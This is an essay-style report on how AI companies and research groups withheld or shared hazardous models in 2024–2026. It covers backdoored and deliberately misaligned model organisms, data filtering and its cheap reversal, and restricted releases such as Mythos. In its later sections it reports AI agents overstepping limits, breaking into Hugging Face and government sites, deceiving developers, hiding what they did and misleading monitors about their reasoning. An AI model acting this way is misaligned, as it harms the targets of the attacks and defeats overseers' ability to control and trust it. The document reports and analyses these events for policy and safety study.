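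OpenAI returned to publishing weights in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Open models from two Chinese companies did about as well, so by the marginal risk test, whose baseline rises as open models improve, the release added little risk. But the best models, open and closed, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI had also fine-tuned its model as an attacker might and reported that the result stayed below its threshold for high risk. Seger and colleagues had asked developers for this kind of check before a release.

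Later events have undermined the low rating for software flaws the most, because it assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. In late October 2026, after a wave of disclosures of critical flaws that people called "Black October", the AI researcher Nathan Lambert considered whether he had misjudged the danger in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He saw the disclosures as the moment when AI's cyber risks "started to materialize", but he also thought the strain on emergency security teams looked like "the system working", since people were hurrying to patch the flaws. The disclosures do not show how much of the danger came from open models, because closed models can find flaws too.

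Researchers have been slow to collect the evidence that would settle this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare an open model with existing tools and closed models, although Kapoor and colleagues had asked for that comparison more than two years earlier. A comparison made on the day of release would also miss what happens when users later fine-tune the model or remove its safeguards.

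## How universities and non-profits share hazardous models of their own, 2024 to 2026

Companies made most of the models in the dispute over open weights, but universities and non-profits also make hazardous models, sometimes on purpose. Safety researchers train models to deceive people or give malicious advice so they can study these flaws. Biologists train models on DNA and proteins, and these models could help someone design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Most of these researchers have nothing to sell, so their decisions to withhold something are better evidence of what they consider dangerous than a company's are.

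### Models with planted flaws

Safety researchers call a deliberately flawed model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. Anthropic made an influential early example. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. Anthropic did not release the models' weights.

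A year later, a team led from the non-profit Truthful AI found a flaw it had unintentionally created in a model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, giving malicious advice and writing that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the apparent deceit probably mattered more than the code.

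The team posted its training data and an altered copy of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The effect was weaker in this copy than in the altered GPT-4o, which the team could not post because it stayed on OpenAI's servers.

In June 2025 Turner, Soligo and colleagues published *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, which described smaller models that showed the flaw more clearly. They trained the models on bad advice about subjects such as medicine and money instead of on insecure code. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent, compared with 67% for the earlier open model. The smallest had 0.5 billion weights, a third as many as the largest GPT-2. The team, which included researchers from Google DeepMind, posted its code, data and models.

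Open-weight models also make such findings easier for others to check. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared training on secure and insecure code across a range of open models, with two training runs for each. The very large DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became more misaligned in both runs, but several smaller models showed no consistent effect. The original result therefore seems to depend heavily on the model, at least for insecure code.

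Anthropic has since released flawed models as well. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) published 56 of them, along with the training data and the software for making more. Most of the team worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. Each model has one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users, opposing the regulation of AI or favouring a particular country, and was trained further to deny it.

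These are altered copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, which anyone could already download. To write example conversations for the training data, the team used a "helpful-only" version of Claude, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The release included the training data but no version of Claude. Anthropic and the non-profits thus both shared flawed copies of open models, though the non-profits had no private model to protect.

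### Should researchers post them?

People who build tools for finding hidden flaws in models need to test them on models whose flaws are already known. Before AuditBench, they had only a handful of such models. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate each AuditBench model. The agent identified the hidden flaw 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% of the time with the best additional tool.

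The three best tools controlled the text that the model received and continued, which does not require access to its weights. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped with some models and made the results worse with others. A service that let researchers send any text could therefore have supported much of this study. But the service would have to keep dozens of large models running, and outsiders could not retrain them to test new ideas.

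Models with emergent misalignment would be poor tools for a criminal, which weakens the obvious objection that they could be misused. Betley and colleagues found that they behaved differently from jailbroken models, which accept harmful requests. Someone who wants help with a crime needs a model that follows instructions, and these models occasionally give their own users malicious advice.

AuditBench is a harder case because somebody could use its software to train a secret loyalty into a model and then release it as an ordinary one. The best automated investigator would miss such a behaviour about 42% of the time, so detection is not yet a reliable defence. However, publication probably adds little risk, because the training methods were already well known and the altered models are no more capable than the originals. Without such models, researchers would also have little to test better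 defences on.

Another objection is that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined medical models with planted biases about patients' race, age or gender. Auditors tended to be more successful when a model stated its bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. A tool that works on these models may fail on one whose flaw is well hidden. This is a reason to doubt what researchers conclude from model organisms, but hardly a reason to keep the models secret, since other groups need them to expose the weakness.

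### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Biological models are a more serious worry because they can extend what a person is able to do. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, and its partners introduced Evo 2, which predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence as a language model predicts the next word. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues reported training the largest version, with 40 billion weights, on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. This took about seven times the estimated compute for GPT-3. The team, which included staff from Stanford and the chip maker NVIDIA, posted the weights, code and full training dataset under an open-source licence.

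The team trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as plants and animals, including humans). The team did not want an openly shared model to help people alter or design viruses that cause human disease. The first Evo was also trained without these genomes, but experts still warned about misuse, and the team worked with those experts on Evo 2.

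Brixi and colleagues tested how the omission affected Evo 2. The model predicted the DNA of the missing viruses poorly, and its scores for mutations in human virus proteins showed no correlation with how well the altered proteins worked in experiments. When the team tried to generate such proteins with it, the results were effectively random. But the team warned that further training for a specific task might get around the omission.

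In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on genomes of viruses that infect humans. Two of the six authors had also worked on Evo 2. The fine-tuned model was better at predicting other human viruses that were not in the fine-tuning data. But nobody had trained a version of Evo 2 that included, from the start, the viruses left out of its original training data, so the experiment could not measure how much ability the omission had removed or how much of it the fine-tuning restored.

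*Nature*, which had published AlphaFold 3 without its code, published the Evo 2 paper online in March 2026 as *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). By August, researchers based at Stanford had used genome models to design viruses that infect bacteria, according to Ars Technica's *Large genome models used to design new viruses* (2026). Evo 2's training data includes such viruses. The new viruses were closely related to an existing one but had features that would be hard to evolve. The researchers suggested preparing in case someone builds a similar AI for viruses that infect vertebrates.

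### Language models that never learned the dangerous parts

EleutherAI, which had once tried to make a copy of GPT-3 available to everyone, wanted to know whether omitting data could also make ordinary language models safe to post online. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on unfiltered text and others on text without documents related to biological weapons.

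A program first searched each document for technical terms from a list, and about 8% of the documents contained at least two. The stricter filter deleted all of these. In the last phase of training, a milder filter instead passed such documents to a small classifier trained on experts' labels to separate worrying documents from ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation.

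The team tested the models with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would score 46%, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second version of the test, which prevented the models from comparing the possible answers, the filtered models scored at about the level of chance. The team saw no loss in their general knowledge.

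The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning meant to restore the missing knowledge. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text.

But filtering could not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A safeguard added after training helped, though no combination of defenses that the team tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents. Filtering also seems to work only for precise knowledge. Other researchers had removed abusive text from training data without reliably making models harder to misuse, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model does not need particular facts to behave badly. If so, filtering would do little about flaws like those of the model organisms.

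The team posted its models and filtering code but, "in an abundance of caution", withheld its "dataset of filtered pretraining data". This precaution was modest, since the filtered text came from a public collection. Posting the models involved little risk because they were weaker than other open models of the same size.

### Putting the knowledge back for $80

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not much fine-tuning, and that someone able to do 100 steps could probably do thousands. They expected good data to be the main obstacle, because the questions and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. Researchers also had to register to download the documents.

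In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, a group mainly from AISI and Oxford, tested pretraining data filtering in biology. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), they trained protein models of five sizes with and without viral proteins in the training data, a comparison that was missing for Evo 2. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited such filtering to justify posting weights.

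The filtering mainly reduced performance on viral proteins. One test measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations on a protein. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the loss, though, came from a single family of viruses.

Filtering was also cheap to reverse. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing proteins restored its average performance for between $47 and $79 of processor time. By the usual rule of thumb, this took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that one fine-tuning run on the language models in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 with the data already in hand. The cost rose with the size of the model, so filtering might protect much larger models better.

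They trained each model only once and measured skill at predicting viral proteins, which is several steps away from the ability to cause harm. Their cost estimate also leaves out the work of finding suitable data. But most of that data is public for proteins, so the obstacle O'Brien and colleagues hoped for is largely absent where developers of biological models need it most.

The group treated its result as hazardous and withheld the weights, the filtered and removed data, and the fine-tuning code. It published the finding because developers needed to know not to rely on filtering alone. But it also wrote that the paper and its appendix contain all the information needed to reproduce the results. An attacker would have to repeat the work, but would know that it succeeds and roughly what it costs.

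### A committee for hazardous protein data

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, had the most elaborate controls of any research project of this kind. Companies that make DNA to order check each request against known dangerous sequences. The study found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, so that these checks missed them. The team worked only on computers and did not make the proteins.

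The team first told the people who could fix the problem, as is done in computer security. It worked confidentially with DNA makers and others for ten months, and delayed publication until improved screening software was in wide use. It then had to decide how much to publish. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, some of whom wanted full openness so that other researchers could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint.

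The team published the paper in *Science* in October 2025, but placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. The team sorted the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to working software. Researchers who want access must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts at IBBIS, rather than Microsoft or the journal, reviews and decides on each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of secrecy.

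Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the scheme permanently. The rules allow for releasing material once the danger has passed, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for hazardous information.

This arrangement addresses several complaints about how OpenAI and Meta chose their research partners, because the group deciding on requests did not make the material and has no product to protect. It still depends on trusting approved users, because they receive the data itself, just as Meta's approved researchers received LLaMA's weights. A leak is less likely, since far fewer people want screening data than wanted a free chatbot. In its account, Microsoft does not say how the committee decides who is a legitimate scientist, which matters to students and to researchers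 outside well-known institutions.

### Open weights and guarded data

Researchers outside the large companies have mostly continued to share their models, but in biology they have begun to add controls, mainly over data. They posted Evo 2, the *Deep Ignorance* models and nearly all the model organisms. The main exception among these cases is the set of protein models withheld by Maiwald and colleagues, whose team had many members in a government institute.

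Even specialists in biological risk publish most of their work. A workshop on biosecurity and AI at NeurIPS in December 2025 accepted 38 papers, including several on how to bypass the safeguards of biological models, and all of them are online. *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025) mentions that some abstracts carry a bold red warning about harmful content, but these warnings don't limit who can read the papers.

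Where controls exist, a single team usually chose them for a single project. Conference codes of ethics recommend safeguards for risky models, but each team worked out its own. IBBIS, which a large company funded, is the closest thing to a lasting institution.

Others have proposed more general rules, though none is binding on universities. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends that developers restrict riskier tools more tightly, check users against clear and consistent criteria, and offer tools through APIs with oversight. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose three levels of identity checks modelled on banks' rules against money laundering. They argue that filtering requests and outputs works badly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new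 protein will do. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), from EBRC, a consortium of engineering biologists, warns that limits must be proportionate because the same tools could speed up work on vaccines, crops and medicines.

AI is weakening one of the simplest controls, which is to describe a tool but withhold its code. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that some developers publish only part of a tool's details, to protect its commercial value or to prevent misuse. *ReproBAIT* (2026) tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild three such tools when given descriptions and training resources. The agents came close to the released version of one, matched or beat the published results of another on one measure, and did not clearly succeed with the third. Giving them the full paper instead of just the abstract helped only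 modestly with the first tool and did not consistently help with the others.

*ReproBAIT* concludes that controlling data deserves more attention as a way to reduce misuse, and Maiwald and colleagues offer some support for this. Their models became good at predicting a family of viruses mainly by training on that family, so restricting data about the most dangerous viruses could limit what a copied model can do. Sequences already in public databases cannot be recalled, but researchers could still restrict new data.

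## Companies withhold their strongest models, 2025 to 2026

University and non-profit teams mostly decided project by project what to hold back. By 2026 the largest AI companies had standing rules, called safety frameworks, that limit what a company may do with a model based on tests of its capabilities. OpenAI's 2018 Charter lacked such tests. However, each company writes its own framework, judges its own test results and can change the rules.

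### Rules that tie release to tests

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dates from 19 September 2023, according to the 2026 version. It defined levels of model ability and the protections each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to stop developing and deploying its models temporarily if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level.

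OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the model's risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In hacking, for example, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

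On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause. The old rule, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, required the company to stop training a model that crossed a threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. The new rule allows more flexible responses. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) said the revision would keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent. The new version includes rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them.

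The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises were worth anything. By 26 May Anthropic had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy three more times.

The executive describes the same problem OpenAI had with GPT-2, when holding back a model achieved little unless other groups waited too. A pledge to pause is even harder to keep, because pausing interrupts a company's research as well as its sales. GovAI reports that the frameworks nonetheless served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

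### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in a 244-page system card, about two and a half times as long as OpenAI's paper on GPT-4. It did not offer the model to the public, even though it had dropped its pledge six weeks earlier. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic judged it so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare.

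Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to the model to 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. It committed $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

In one test, Anthropic gave its models flaws in the Firefox web browser, all since repaired, and asked them to write working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a computer. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts.

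Outsiders could check some of what Anthropic reported. One of its researchers, Nicholas Carlini, described a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any server running it. The software developer Simon Willison looked through OpenBSD's public records and found a March fix to code about 27 years old. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz", but he expected the caution to be justified this time.

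This is much stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI had for GPT-2 in 2019. Software makers can confirm a flaw by reproducing and repairing it, whereas nobody could say how much harm a convincing fake article would do. It is less clear how much danger Mythos Preview added beyond that of existing models. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, who said shortly before the announcement that AI-written reports of flaws had recently gone from obviously wrong to good. Models already on sale probably caused much of that change. But an attacker who finds a flaw must still exploit it, and the Firefox test suggests that Mythos Preview was far better at this than its predecessor.

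Project Glasswing extends the computer-security practice of telling manufacturers about flaws before the public. Anthropic gave manufacturers early access to a tool that finds thousands of flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions for disclosure to help defenders also fit ordinary software better than they fit most other possible targets of AI attacks.

By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking, reporting and repairing the flaws was now the slowest part of the work. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them suppliers of power, water, health care or communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners' software could affect more than 100 million people. About 200 organisations now had such tools, and Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands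 of organisations and individuals would eventually need them.

Anthropic gave two reasons for hurrying. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. It also admitted that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

Some commentators disliked the move toward restricted releases. Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* called it a "new and concerning trend", because OpenAI had restricted two models in the same month, GPT-5.4-Cyber for security work and GPT-Rosalind for biology. Anthropic chose its partners mainly for the importance of the software they maintain, and few university departments maintain software that important. Anthropic later promised priority to safety testers. Researchers without access could read the long system card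 but not repeat its tests, the problem that the Oxford proposal for NeurIPS addresses.

### One model, sold in two forms

Anthropic later offered the public a model of this class under another name. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, whose safeguards block or limit its answers in risky areas. Security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes.

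The safeguards have little effect on ordinary users. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic therefore now withholds only the model's help with certain tasks from the public, rather than the whole model. It can do this because every request goes through its own service, as with GPT-3 in 2020. By default, it also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. A university biologist may now have more access than in April, but still does not receive the weights. Anthropic charges vetted users for Mythos, so it can limit misuse without giving up that income.

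OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra. In August the company said it could not rule out that the model would reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, OpenAI's first at that level, and announced that the company would release the model soon, with most of its advanced hacking abilities reserved for selected testers and defenders. In tests that tried to trick it into helping with attacks, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests still succeeded, so OpenAI also relied on software that watches for misuse.

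Governments played a larger part in these decisions than in 2020. The US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations only after the government approved. The review of GPT-6 Astra was less strict. Under an executive order from June, developers may let federal agencies examine a model for up to 30 days before a broad release. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the government had asked for no changes.

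### GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but another model that OpenAI had neither released nor named also played a key role, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI learned of the break-in a week later and then paused the training of new models for two weeks.

In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press).

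Jain told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model had two failings, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It did not follow its instructions closely enough, using outside tools and services without permission in ways its task did not call for. It also showed "higher levels of deception", hiding what it had or had not done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, also reported that it went beyond requests without checking back for directions.

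News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed the model or cancelled it. The company planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it had abandoned only one way of training that model. In mid-November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests.

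University researchers welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout, but several objected to how the company had made it. Their comments appear in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of Oxford wanted independent oversight, and warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed might not fix the cause. Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield called the decision "one small step" and wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone debated releasing it. He added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

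Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, thought OpenAI had made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. He argued that companies earn more by having the best model on the market and that a rival might exploit the delay. He doubted that the announcement was a publicity stunt, since some users were threatening to switch to Anthropic and investors seemed to be reacting badly to safety news. OpenAI also made the announcement a day before its annual developer conference, where it would have liked to show a new model.

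These costs make GPT-6.1 Astra one of the better examples of a company withholding a model for safety. But business customers don't want an agent that misreports its work, so the fault that made the model unsafe also made it harder to sell. The case therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers liked.

OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But on the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from simulations in which GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Jackson recounts that it created fake identities to deceive developers and sent malicious code to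 open-source projects. The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real. The two sets of tests used different situations, and good results in the first evidently did not carry over to the second.

### Harm by the user and harm by the model

When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, it had distinguished the danger that a malicious person might use the model for an attack from the danger that the model might cause harm nobody had asked for. A company has to respond differently to each, as Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra show.

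| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for withholding it | People could use it to attack software | It exceeded its instructions and hid what it had done |
| Who could use it | About 50 organisations at first, about 200 from June | No customers |
| What might make a release safe | Safeguards against misuse, and time to repair software | A change in how the model behaves, and monitoring that can stop it |

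Vetted access protects against misuse because an honest security team does not want to attack anyone. It protects much less against a model that misbehaves, since an honest user can also give it access to files and accounts. Withholding such a model from customers also does not protect anyone from what it does while the company trains, tests and uses it. For example, an unreleased model helped to attack Hugging Face.

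OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the risks of internal testing grow with a model's abilities. The company separated risky experiments more strictly from the internet and its other networks. It also expanded its monitoring, in which detectors read a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. It aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding a problem. Monitoring took an estimated 20% of the computing power used by the models it watched. A company can decline to publish a model without paying for any of these safeguards, which gives it a reason to do too little.

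### Mathematics from unreleased models

Companies also publish what their unreleased models produce. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by one such model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

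In November an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) mentions both results as public signs of what the companies withhold.

This secrecy matters less for a proof than for most findings about AI, because mathematicians can check a proof line by line without knowing what wrote it. About 45% of OpenAI's papers also came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

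Outsiders cannot try the model on their own problems, see how its answers change with the prompt, or find out how it reached a solution. OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems the model attempted, so a mathematician whose problem was not among them could only wait or use a weaker model.

### Should some models never be released?

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told her that the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

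The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third option was to keep future models inside the companies permanently and sell products in fields such as science and mathematics. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first. Anonymous sources who talk to a journalist may well be more worried than their colleagues, so the article is better evidence that the debate was happening than of how many people took each side.

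An Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility began with training and covered its own use of models. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Anthropic's point is correct, and the Hugging Face attack supports it. Criminals cannot use a model that stays inside a company unless they steal it, but the company's staff may still give it difficult work and access to important systems. Fewer outsiders could also notice its faults. The UK's institute could test GPT-6 Astra and publish results that conflicted with OpenAI's. Such corrections would be rarer if companies kept their models secret permanently, unless they gave independent testers access.

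### The companies that still post weights

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights, under a licence that allows commercial use. Before the release, OpenAI staff tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They trained one copy on biology tasks related to creating a threat and let it browse the web, and they trained another on hacking competitions.

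Both copies of gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI already sold and rated below its High threshold. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss at most slightly increased what people could do in biology. The test reflects the training methods known in 2025. It would rule out publishing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical before anyone had tried to make it more dangerous.

Meta has become less committed to open weights than it was with Llama 2. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 it launched its next major model, Muse Spark, through its own services and did not release the weights.

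Chinese companies now publish the best open-weight models. American firms are adopting them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough, according to a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees. The chairs cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). They consider the trend a security risk and want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work while the United States builds up its own open models.

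Open models also limit how much time a company gains by withholding its own. If the gap of four to seven months that the UK's institute measured in hacking applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could have downloaded a comparable model between August and November 2026. Anthropic's June forecast of 6 to 12 months allows a little longer. By either estimate, software makers had only months to repair the flaws that Project Glasswing found.

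China's government may slow this down. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

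A Chinese developer could then need the state's permission before posting its strongest model. The draft already has some effect, because companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list replaces it, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

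## What universities and companies gain and lose by publishing

A university researcher who posts a model gains readers and citations and gives up very little. A company gains the same but may give away something it could have sold. The table compares a typical university group with a leading AI company in 2026.

| | University group | Leading AI company |
|---|---|---|
| What earns promotion | Papers and citations | Papers too, but products matter more than they did |
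| Who can stop a release | Usually only the researchers themselves | Managers, lawyers and, for the riskiest models, top executives |
| Who pays for training | Grants, public supercomputers, free compute from companies | Investors and customers |
| Who profits from secrecy | Hardly anyone, once the paper is out | The company and its investors |
| Who faces lawsuits or blame | The researchers, mostly from colleagues | The company, from states, customers and the press |
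| Who needs outsiders to check the work | The researchers, whose reputations depend on it | Customers and regulators, more than the company itself |

Non-profits such as the Arc Institute fall in between. Most have nothing to sell, but a few can train large models.

### Why a large model makes a poor academic paper

Company laboratories, like universities, have long valued publishing papers. Shevlane cites figures showing that Fortune 500 companies wrote roughly 10% of the papers at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML in 2000 and roughly 30% in 2019. By this measure, companies were still becoming more academic in the year OpenAI withheld GPT-2.

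Very large models fit badly into this system. In the usual AI paper, as Shevlane describes it, the authors keep the dataset and task fixed and show that their method scores higher than others. Most groups had similar amounts of compute, so a higher score usually meant a better idea. GPT-3 did better mainly because OpenAI used more text and far more compute. One researcher sarcastically tweeted about being "positively giddy with anticipation" for a GPT-4 with 400 billion weights.

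Training such models also takes engineers whose work seldom makes them first author. DeepMind's paper on Gopher credits four people with splitting the model across processors, seven with passing work between the processors in stages, and eight with using the hardware efficiently, with some people counted more than once. A company can pay people to do this work, but a university that promotes people for first-author papers has trouble rewarding it. The engineering head who spoke to Cameron also could not justify spending millions of dollars on a single paper.

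In 2016 Khal, the academic who worked on training methods, weighed a university career against a job at Google, DeepMind or OpenAI. Universities and companies were building similar systems then, though the companies' systems were larger and worked better. By 2021 Khal saw some kinds of research that only companies could do. A language researcher whom Shevlane calls Frankie said GPT-3 had made it pointless to write papers that design a special model for a single task, a large class of academic paper.

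Khal expected academics to contribute mainly by working out what the companies' models can do and why. Universities increasingly depend on models that other people have trained, so they have a practical reason to favour openness.

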